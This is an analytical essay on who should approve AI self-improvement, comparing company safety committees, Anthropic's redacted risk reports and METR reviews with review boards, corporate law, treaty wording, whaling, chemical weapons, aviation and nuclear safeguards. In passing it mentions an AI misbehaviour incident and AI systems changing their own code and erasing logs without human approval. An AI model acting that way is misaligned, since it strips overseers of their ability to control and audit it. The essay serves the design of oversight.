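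In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is serious because publishing methods for faster self-improvement could increase the danger. But he is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. A government examiner bound to secrecy could have read the redacted details without publishing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study and urges Congress to subpoena the full version.

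#### A factor just below two

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so small differences near that figure matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

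The public sentence was defensible, but it left out a doubt that an outside regulator would have wanted to know about. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Crossing the threshold would not have brought in a new approver, so the company had less to gain from concluding that it had not crossed than it would have had under its old pledge.

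In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and framing, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that the public did not. METR could publish its disagreement both times, but it could not make Anthropic delay anything.

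### Review boards and biosafety committees

In medicine, institutions have appointed the reviewers of their own research for decades. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts, and universities and hospitals usually appoint their own boards. Federal rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to provide information.

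If one of these boards rejects a study, the institution's officials, including a university's president, cannot lawfully approve it. Most reviewers inside AI companies lack this power, and the chief executive can usually overrule an advisory safety committee.

In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department concluded that the boards reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, and that conflicts threatened their independence. Eric Campbell and colleagues (2006) surveyed board members at 100 American academic institutions and found that 36% had had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. About 15% had seen their board consider a proposal from a company with which they had such a relationship, or from its competitor. Of that group, 58% always disclosed the tie and 23% never did. Most members thought that colleagues' ties had never improperly influenced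 a decision, but people may not notice such influence.

An outside reviewer still has a conflict of interest if the applicant pays for the review. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, made up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then asked three commercial review boards to approve a human trial. Two boards rejected the trial and the third approved it. The test covered too few boards to measure how common such failures are, but it showed that an applicant could look for a lenient reviewer. An AI developer that chose its own auditor could do the same.

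Biosafety committees, which oversee genetic engineering at institutions funded by the US National Institutes of Health, need at least five members, including two from outside the institution. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. Many could not supply useful records, and some had rarely or never met. The group had a cause to promote, but federal officials acted on one of its later findings. Through public-records requests, it discovered that Texas A&M University had failed to report a researcher's 2006 infection with Brucella, a dangerous bacterium. The officials suspended the university's work with such agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

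Texas A&M is a public university, so outsiders could demand its records, but they have no similar right against an AI company. A university can also usually survive the rejection of one study, whereas Anthropic has told investors that it needs self-improvement to compete. The conflict of interest is therefore likely to be stronger in an AI company than in most institutions that host these boards.

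### What directors owe in law

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, fall under Delaware corporate law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. A board that read a careful report and then approved a dangerous training run would probably win a shareholder lawsuit even if the run went badly.

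Directors have a duty of oversight, which dates from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that directors can breach this duty by utterly failing to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

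In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. A similar claim over the Boeing 737 MAX went forward in 2021. But the courts dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a large cyberattack, because the shareholders had not alleged facts showing bad faith.

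According to the Stanford analysis, if a company's core product depends on recursive self-improvement, its board should oversee the safety of that process as seriously as an ice-cream maker's board should oversee contamination. The board should find out whether AI systems can change their own code without human approval and whether the company keeps records that nobody can alter. Officers have a similar duty within their own areas, so a technology chief who learned that self-modification was erasing logs and told nobody could also be liable. No court has yet applied these rules to self-improvement. A claim against a board would be easier to make where a statute such as California's SB 53 already requires risk reports, because courts are more willing to hold a board liable for ignoring the law than for taking a business risk.

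Even a successful claim would usually compensate the company, because shareholders bring these cases on its behalf. The public would benefit only indirectly, through directors asking more questions. The duty also does not require a well-informed board to refuse a project.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may consider more than stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they considered him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a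 public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

The directors can therefore refuse a profitable but dangerous project without betraying their shareholders, though they don't have to. Delaware law accepts almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike. Only shareholders with a sufficiently large holding can sue to enforce the duty, so a person in Kenya or Peru whom the company endangered could not. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

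Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further, because its financially disinterested trustees can replace a majority of the board. But according to the prospectus, a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, so outside investors will struggle to force a reckless decision on Anthropic. The same arrangement strengthens the founders, including the chief executive, who approves the risk reports.

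### Remedies that inform and remedies that transfer the decision

Outsiders learn more about a developer's decision when it is externally reviewed, but how much more depends on who controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They still had only the company's internal report to work from. Williams and Freund warned in February that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because independent review was required only in narrow conditions.

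Anthropic loosened its control in October by giving six people from METR company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Because they work inside the company, these evaluators can notice problems that no report mentions, which a reviewer given only one document cannot do. But they may come to depend on Anthropic's goodwill, because it grants their access and could presumably end it. Even when evaluators control their conclusions, the public may not see the evidence, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed.

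The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed on-site inspectors for frontier laboratories in September 2026. Inspectors who can only observe and report are embedded evaluators, while those who can halt a run are approvers, or at least hold a veto. A proposal for inspectors therefore leaves it largely unclear who decides unless it specifies what happens when an inspector objects.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see which caused the behaviour. These investigations could correct a developer's account of what went wrong, but they would start only after a failure.

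Whistleblower protection is useful when a developer hides something from all its official reviewers. In 2024 OpenAI was criticized for exit agreements that let it cancel former employees' vested shares if they disparaged the company, and it released them from those terms. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who hold its regular level of clearance, so many people could notice if the public version misled readers. But an employee who reports a danger needs an authority that can act on it.

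| Remedy | What it adds | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| External review of risk reports | Criticism of the company's reasoning | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Direct knowledge of internal work | The developer |
| On-site inspectors who only report | Earlier warning of a problem | The developer |
| Independent investigation of incidents | A check on the company's account | The developer |
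| Whistleblower protection | Information the company has withheld | The developer, unless an authority can intervene |
| Veto for trustees or an internal board | Refusal by people with less at stake | The trustees or board, inside the company |
| Inspectors with power to halt work | Refusal from outside | Shared between the developer and the inspectors |
| Licensing regulator | Refusal from outside, before work starts | The regulator |

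A company could grant some of these vetoes by contract, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic, for example, could promise not to start a large autonomous research project without METR's written consent. But the parties could amend the contract, and a company under pressure could decline to renew it or choose a more agreeable evaluator. A statute would remove those options and also bind competitors.

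## Whether an internal or national permit can satisfy an international ban

A statute can bind every developer in one country, but many campaigners want an international ban on unapproved self-improvement. Under such a ban, a permit from a company's own safety committee or government would be enough only if it came from the approver the treaty requires. If the treaty required "human approval", the committee's signature would probably be enough. If it named a national authority, the company would need a government licence. If it named an international body, neither permit would be enough.

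### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind the states that join them and don't normally create duties for companies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that AI developers have no duty under international human rights law to guard against an existential threat, although there is some movement towards giving companies such duties.

An international ban applies to a company when the company's government writes it into national law. The Australian Government (1994) did this for chemical weapons. Its statute makes it an offence to produce listed chemicals except as a permit allows, to break the permit's conditions or to interfere with monitoring equipment. Governments can be slow to do this. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States from April 1997, but Congress did not pass the statute applying it to American companies until October 1998.

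If a company does something the treaty forbids, other governments have a claim only against a state. Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that courts often treat as a statement of existing law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A company's conduct normally isn't attributable to the state, but it is if the company uses governmental powers given to it by law, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A government that ordered a laboratory to automate its research would therefore be responsible for the work, and a government that took over an unauthorized run and declared it a national project might be responsible too.

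Even when a company acts alone, the state may have breached its own duty to prevent what happened. *State responsibility* (2001), the commentary by the UN's International Law Commission on the articles it drafted, gives two examples. In 1923 attackers in Greece killed the chairman and several members of a commission marking the border with Albania. A panel of jurists concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch the criminals. Similarly, a state is not responsible merely because a crowd seizes a foreign embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect or regain the embassy.

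Lawyers call this standard "due diligence". A state must make a serious effort, but it does not break the law if that effort fails. Even a duty to "ensure" a result may require no more than this. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what states that sponsor seabed mining must do to ensure that their contractors obey the rules. It held that a sponsoring state must do its utmost but does not guarantee the result, and that riskier activities require more care. Drafters who want a state to be responsible for every forbidden training run, however hard it tried to stop the run, would have to write that explicitly.

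Under the UN articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A state with no licensing law and no inspectors would not breach a bare duty to prevent forbidden runs until one took place. To make that state act sooner, an AI treaty would need a separate duty to pass a law and appoint inspectors by a fixed date.

A state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, arguing that its neutrality orders prohibited the passage. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument because Germany had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open. Similarly, a national licence for AI research would not be a defence if a treaty on AI required somebody else's consent.

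### How to read "human approval"

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules for interpreting treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. An interpreter starts, in good faith, from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that establishes their agreement. If the meaning is still ambiguous, or the result is manifestly absurd or unreasonable, the interpreter can use the negotiating records to determine the meaning.

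In ordinary English, a company executive is a human and can give approval. A government that wanted a stricter reading could argue from the treaty's purpose, since a ban meant to protect the world achieves little if the company that wants the run can approve it. This argument would help in challenging sham approval, such as an employee approving changes without opening them. It is much less likely to establish that "human" means "government", because the drafters could easily have written "government" and a rule that only stops machines from acting entirely alone is not absurd.

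The negotiating records might change the answer if they showed that every delegation understood "human approval" as an official licence. The parties can also give a term a special meaning, but whoever relies on that meaning has to establish that the parties intended it. Defining the term in the treaty would be safer than relying on either argument.

Translation could cause another dispute. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each authentic language version of a treaty has equal authority, and whoever interprets the treaty looks for the meaning that best reconciles the versions. A Chinese version might translate "approval" as *pizhun*, which usually suggests permission from a superior or an official body. That word would describe a company committee's permission less naturally than "approval" does.

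### Japan's permits to kill whales for research

Under Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, a "Contracting Government may grant to any of its nationals a special permit" to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit", and whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the convention's other rules. The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, where every member state has a seat, but doesn't need the commission's consent.

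This exemption became much more valuable in 1982, when the Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In November 2005 it started a second programme, JARPA II, before the Commission's scientists had finished reviewing the first. Japan granted the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a Japanese foundation established in 1987.

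Australia sued in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) compares the annual targets in Japan's research plan with the whales Japan killed:

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
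| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons, ten of them in the first |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

Japan argued that the state issuing a permit is in the best position to judge its own scientists' proposals. It first asked the court to intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that a permit must be objectively reasonable. Australia argued for an objective test from the start and proposed four criteria for genuine research, including peer review and a rule against killing whales when other methods would work.

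The court rejected Australia's criteria as a definition of research and declined to write its own. But it held that whether a state's permit serves research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan had to explain the objective basis for its decision. The court did not judge whether the science was important or treat officials' other motives or the sale of whale meat as enough to invalidate a permit.

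JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. The court accepted that some of the data required killing whales, but found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer by making more use of non-lethal methods. The programme's objectives overlapped considerably with JARPA's, yet the minke target had roughly doubled. By Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were too small to provide the information the programme needed. Japan kept its targets even when catches fell far below them, while maintaining that the smaller catches could still produce meaningful results. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

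On 31 March 2014 the court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium and two other restrictions. The court ordered it to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented, disagreed with the majority about the convention's basic character and how to interpret it.

A national permit can therefore fail an international test even when the treaty lets the state issue it. Australia won because Article VIII limits the purpose of the permits as well as naming who grants them. If it had required only "the permission of the national government", the court would have had no research purpose to measure the catch against. Similarly, an AI treaty that allowed national permits "for purposes of safety research" would give a court more to review than one that allowed self-improvement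 with any national permit, which would leave it very little.

The case also shows that a right to be consulted achieves little. Japan had to submit its proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee for comment, and the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to three that it had met this requirement. But the committee could not make a binding assessment, as the court noted in the full judgment. The WHO's smallpox committee, by contrast, advises a body that can reject an experiment.

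The remedy was slow and narrow. The lawsuit took nearly four years, and Japan kept issuing permits during it. Payne notes in *Australia v. Japan* (2014) that the judgment did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future research permits that met the convention's requirements. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, but in 2015 it started a new programme there with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea.

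In December 2018, after the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again, Japan gave notice that it would leave the convention. It left on 30 June 2019 and stopped the Antarctic hunt, which Australia had successfully challenged in court. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, for which it no longer needed a research permit.

An AI case might never reach the court. Australia could sue because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. A treaty between them would have to give a tribunal power to hear disputes and to suspend a training run during the case, because a judgment four years after the run would be almost useless.

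### Approval in space and in chemical laboratories

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also relies on national approval, but it makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. This responsibility is an exception to the usual rule that a company's conduct isn't attributed to the state. Under Article VI, companies' activities in space require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty".

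A company's board therefore cannot authorize its own launch, and a government must keep supervising the activity after it issues a licence. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because it feared they would be too hard to track. The company launched them from India without a licence in January 2018 and later agreed to pay $900,000.

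Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty sets no numerical limit on what a state may authorize and gives no international body a veto. It also doesn't define the "appropriate" state, so it may be unclear which state must authorize a launch when a company from one country launches from another. The same problem would arise if an American company's AI agents designed a training run in California and ran it on chips in the Gulf. A treaty could require approval from both the company's home state and the state where the chips are.

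The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines national approval with limits that the state cannot waive. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, restricts the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous category, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must normally produce them at "a single small-scale facility approved by the State Party", with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each.

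The rules are looser for smaller operations. A state may approve one further facility that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may also approve others that each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes needs no approval under these rules and doesn't have to declare its work.

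The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, does not decide whether a facility may exist. But the state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens and report each year what it makes, uses and stores. Inspectors visit the approved facilities and can install monitoring instruments there. The state and the Organisation must also agree on inspection procedures before a new facility starts work, so a disagreement about access could delay its opening.

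This model would suit AI self-improvement better than either of the others. The state would approve the project, the treaty would cap its size, and inspectors would check the state's account. The size would be hard to measure because, although inspectors can weigh sarin, they have no agreed unit for how much of a research programme an AI system is conducting. Computing power is easier to count, but a cap on it would miss improvements that need little computing.

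### One training run under three drafts

Suppose treaty drafters are considering three endings for a sentence that begins "Each party shall take all necessary measures to prevent training runs designed by AI systems". A company in a member state asks an AI system to design a training run for its next model. The company's safety committee reads and approves the plan. The company starts the run, and its home state either objects or stays silent.

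If the treaty bans such runs "without human approval," the run is probably lawful under it in both cases, because people examined and approved it. The treaty requires a human to approve, and other officials' objections don't cancel that approval. The home state could still stop the run under its own law. If it did not, a rival government could claim a breach only by showing that the approval was a sham, perhaps because the committee never saw the real plan or had no power to refuse it.

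If the treaty bans self-improvement "without authorization by the competent national authority," the committee's approval no longer counts. If the home state objects, the run is unauthorized, and the company breaks national law if the state has passed a licensing statute. The state has complied with the treaty if it used the powers it had, for instance by getting a court order and cutting off the electricity. It is probably in breach if it only objected in writing and let the run finish.

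The home state's silence does not count as authorization. The state is in breach if it knew about the run, or would have known with reasonable monitoring, and did nothing. If it never passed a licensing statute, the company may have broken no law, and the state alone is at fault. The words "express written authorization" would keep a government from avoiding this result by treating an application as approved after thirty days without an answer.

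This draft would also let a government pass a law naming each developer's safety committee as the "competent national authority" for that developer's projects. The committee would then be using governmental power, so its decisions would count as the state's own under the UN articles. Other governments could hold the state responsible for them, but they would struggle to prove that the company lacked a permit. To close this loophole, the treaty would have to require an authority independent of the applicant.

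The treaty prohibits the run "without the consent of the Agency", an international body set up by the treaty, so neither the company's committee nor its home state can make the run lawful alone. If the home state objects, it must still take the necessary measures to stop the run. If it stays silent, it is in breach unless it could not reasonably have known about the run. If it gives the company a licence, the company may have complied with every national law, but the licence is itself strong evidence of a breach by the state, which has approved what it promised to prevent.

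If the Agency consented, the treaty would no longer require the home state to prevent the run, but the state could still refuse permission under national law.

| Ending of the ban | Home state objects, but the company proceeds | Home state stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| "without human approval" | No breach of the treaty; the company may have broken national law | No breach |
| "without authorization by the competent national authority" | The company breaks national law; the state is in breach if it did too little to stop the run | The state is in breach if it knew or should have known; the company breaks national law if there is a licensing statute |
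| "without the consent of the Agency" | The state is in breach if it did too little; the company breaks national law if that law contains the ban | The state is in breach if it knew or should have known; a national licence would be no defence |

None of the drafts would bind a state that had not joined, because a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent. A company could move its run to such a state. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by forbidding members to transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and an AI treaty could do the same for advanced chips and unreleased models.

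A state in breach would have to end the breach and repair the injury it caused. Because the ban would protect every member, even a state that suffered no particular injury could demand that the breach stop. Other states could suspend some of their own obligations to press the violator to comply, but these countermeasures could not include the threat or use of force. Strikes on data centres, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows as a last resort, would therefore need a legal basis outside the law of countermeasures.

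The choice of approver also affects when a rival may abandon the ban. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or terminate it. In a larger treaty, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Unapproved self-improvement by a leading state might have that effect. If a committee at a Chinese company approved a dangerous run under a treaty that required only human approval, China would not have broken the treaty, and the United States could not suspend it on that ground. If the treaty required the Agency's consent, the United States could argue that China's failure to stop the run entitled it to resume its own programme.

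### Why the wording matters before there is a treaty

AI law has no such treaty, although the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for one, so the wording is still open. If diplomats copied the rule from the IDAIS statement, which requires "human" approval, a company's own staff could give it. Changing "human" to "competent national authority" would be easy in a draft but would take an amendment after ratification.

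Negotiators might still prefer a vague phrase that everyone can sign, and plan to clarify it later. A treaty that names no approver could at least establish inspections and regular meetings, but the state that benefits from the vagueness can usually block the clarification. For example, Australia relied on Commission resolutions that discouraged killing whales for research, but the court held that those adopted without Japan's support could not count as an agreement between the parties about what Article VIII meant. The resolutions that Japan did support only asked governments to consider other methods.

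Amendments can have the same problem. The Whaling Commission can change the convention's detailed rules by a three-quarters majority, but a change doesn't bind a state that objects to it in time. Payne notes that Norway and Iceland were still whaling in 2014 because their objections freed them from the moratorium. If an AI treaty left the choice of approver to a later vote under similar rules, the countries with frontier laboratories could object and continue to approve their own projects.

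Precise wording can't stop a powerful state from leaving a treaty it finds inconvenient, as Japan did, but it can make leaving slower and more visible. Japan revoked its permits when it lost, and it had to give only about six months' notice to withdraw. The Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice where a treaty has no withdrawal clause but implies a right to leave. An AI treaty could set a longer notice period and keep the ban in force throughout that period. A government that had promised only "human approval" would not need to leave, because its companies could approve their own runs without breaching the treaty.

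## Whether international review can rely on national regulators' findings

Even a treaty that clearly requires an international agency's consent leaves open how the agency decides. It could assess every project itself, or it could accept the findings of the company's national regulator. An agency that always relied on national regulators would have the power to refuse a project but no information of its own to base that decision on.

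### What a second assessment costs and what it adds

Repeating an assessment takes computing power, time and scarce experts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes ran two standard hacking tests with 119 tasks in total. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. This adds up to a budget of almost three billion tokens per model, not counting reruns with different settings or the work of reading what the model did.

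Studying a whole research programme takes longer. METR needed eleven weeks for its study of Anthropic. If ten countries each insisted on such a study, the company's researchers would answer the same questions ten times. Its secrets would also be at greater risk. If each visiting team had a 2% chance of leaking an important method, the chance of at least one leak from ten teams would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

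Relying on one regulator avoids these costs but leaves its mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a national regulator misses a serious flaw one time in five. If an international team misses flaws equally often but works independently, both will miss the same flaw only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the international team only reads the regulator's report, the figure stays close to 20%. It also stays high if both teams run the same test and that test can't detect certain flaws, so a second assessment is most useful when it uses different people and methods.

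### Between repeating the work and taking it on trust

One of several compromises used in other fields is mutual recognition, in which two authorities accept each other's approvals, usually after comparing their rules. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a member state must recognize another member's certificate of airworthiness for an aircraft if the issuing state's requirements meet the international minimum.

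In a peer review, officials from other countries examine a regulator's powers, staff and past work. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, reviews its members this way and publishes a list of countries with weak controls. An audit of the national system examines similar things, but a permanent international body conducts it against a fixed standard.

Peer reviews and audits can show that a regulator is competent, but not whether it judged a particular project correctly. Checking that requires spot checks, in which someone redoes the work behind some of the regulator's decisions.

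Spot checks save the most effort when there are many similar cases. If a regulator wrongly approved 100 of 1,000 factories, inspectors who visited 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 100. If it wrongly approved one of ten AI projects, the same error rate, inspectors who checked three at random would have only a 30% chance of finding it. Few companies can afford frontier research, so an international agency might as well check all their largest projects.

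### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of reliance began when an American regulator relied on the manufacturer. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA approved the first version in March 2017.

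The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. MCAS was fairly benign at first but became much more aggressive during development, and the safety documents were not kept up to date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training wasn't fully aware of the function either.

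Foreign regulators relied on the FAA in turn. An agreement between the European Union and the United States had been in place since May 2011. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), said his agency had become progressively less involved in projects the FAA approved under this agreement. A European approval therefore depended on the FAA's knowledge, which depended on what Boeing had told it.

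A 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and another crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. MCAS had activated on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. China's regulator had accepted the American certificate, but it was the first to ground the aircraft, on 11 March. EASA followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU, to review its work alongside American experts. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". The panel was more careful, noting that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry and that heavy delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

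AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* reports that EASA made its own extended review of the design a condition of the 737 MAX's return. EASA also carried out its own test flights and simulator sessions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA lifted its 22-month ban on 27 January 2021, so the independent review kept the aircraft out of European service for only about ten weeks longer than the FAA's review kept it out of American service. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023.

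### Reliance in aviation since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them. The FAA had already taken back from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the others. Ky said in 2021 that EASA would judge American aircraft more independently, and in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) EASA committed to watching the MAX closely in service.

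A dispute in 2026 showed another way reliance can go wrong. On 29 January President Trump accused Canada of wrongfully refusing to certify business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He threatened to decertify Canadian-built aircraft and impose a 50% tariff, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. Canada's regulator approved two models on 15 February and the other two on 23 February, as Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) also reported.

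The FAA's own approval of the last two models was conditional. Newsday reported that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the jets worked properly in conditions where ice might form in the fuel system. Canada's transport minister denied that political pressure had decided the matter, and the engineers may well have been ready to approve the jets anyway. But a third country could not easily tell whether Canada's approval was an independent technical judgment or a concession in a trade dispute. The findings of an AI regulator whose government faced similar threats would be equally hard to rely on.

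### How nuclear inspectors use a state's accounts

Nuclear safeguards combine reliance on national findings with independent checks more systematically. Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to make nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. The model for their agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

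Under paragraph 7, the state must "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings. This verification "shall include, inter alia, independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency", but the IAEA must also "take due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Under paragraph 31, it must avoid unnecessarily duplicating the state's work.

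Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books should show 105. If a physical count finds 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. Its inspectors can examine the records, check the instruments, take duplicate samples and make their own measurements. If they only read the books, an operator could hide a theft by falsifying them.

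The inspection effort depends partly on how far the IAEA can trust the national system. The IAEA considers whether plant operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system, whether reports arrive promptly and whether past reports matched its own measurements. The agreement also limits routine inspections. For most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is generally 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the quantity in "effective kilograms", a unit that adjusts for the type of material. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 up to 1,200. The IAEA can carry out some routine inspections at random and without notice.

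States can still protect some of their secrets from IAEA inspectors. A state can object to a particular inspector, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board. It can also ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking copies away. Similar terms would suit an AI laboratory that wanted to show inspectors its training code on site without giving them copies.

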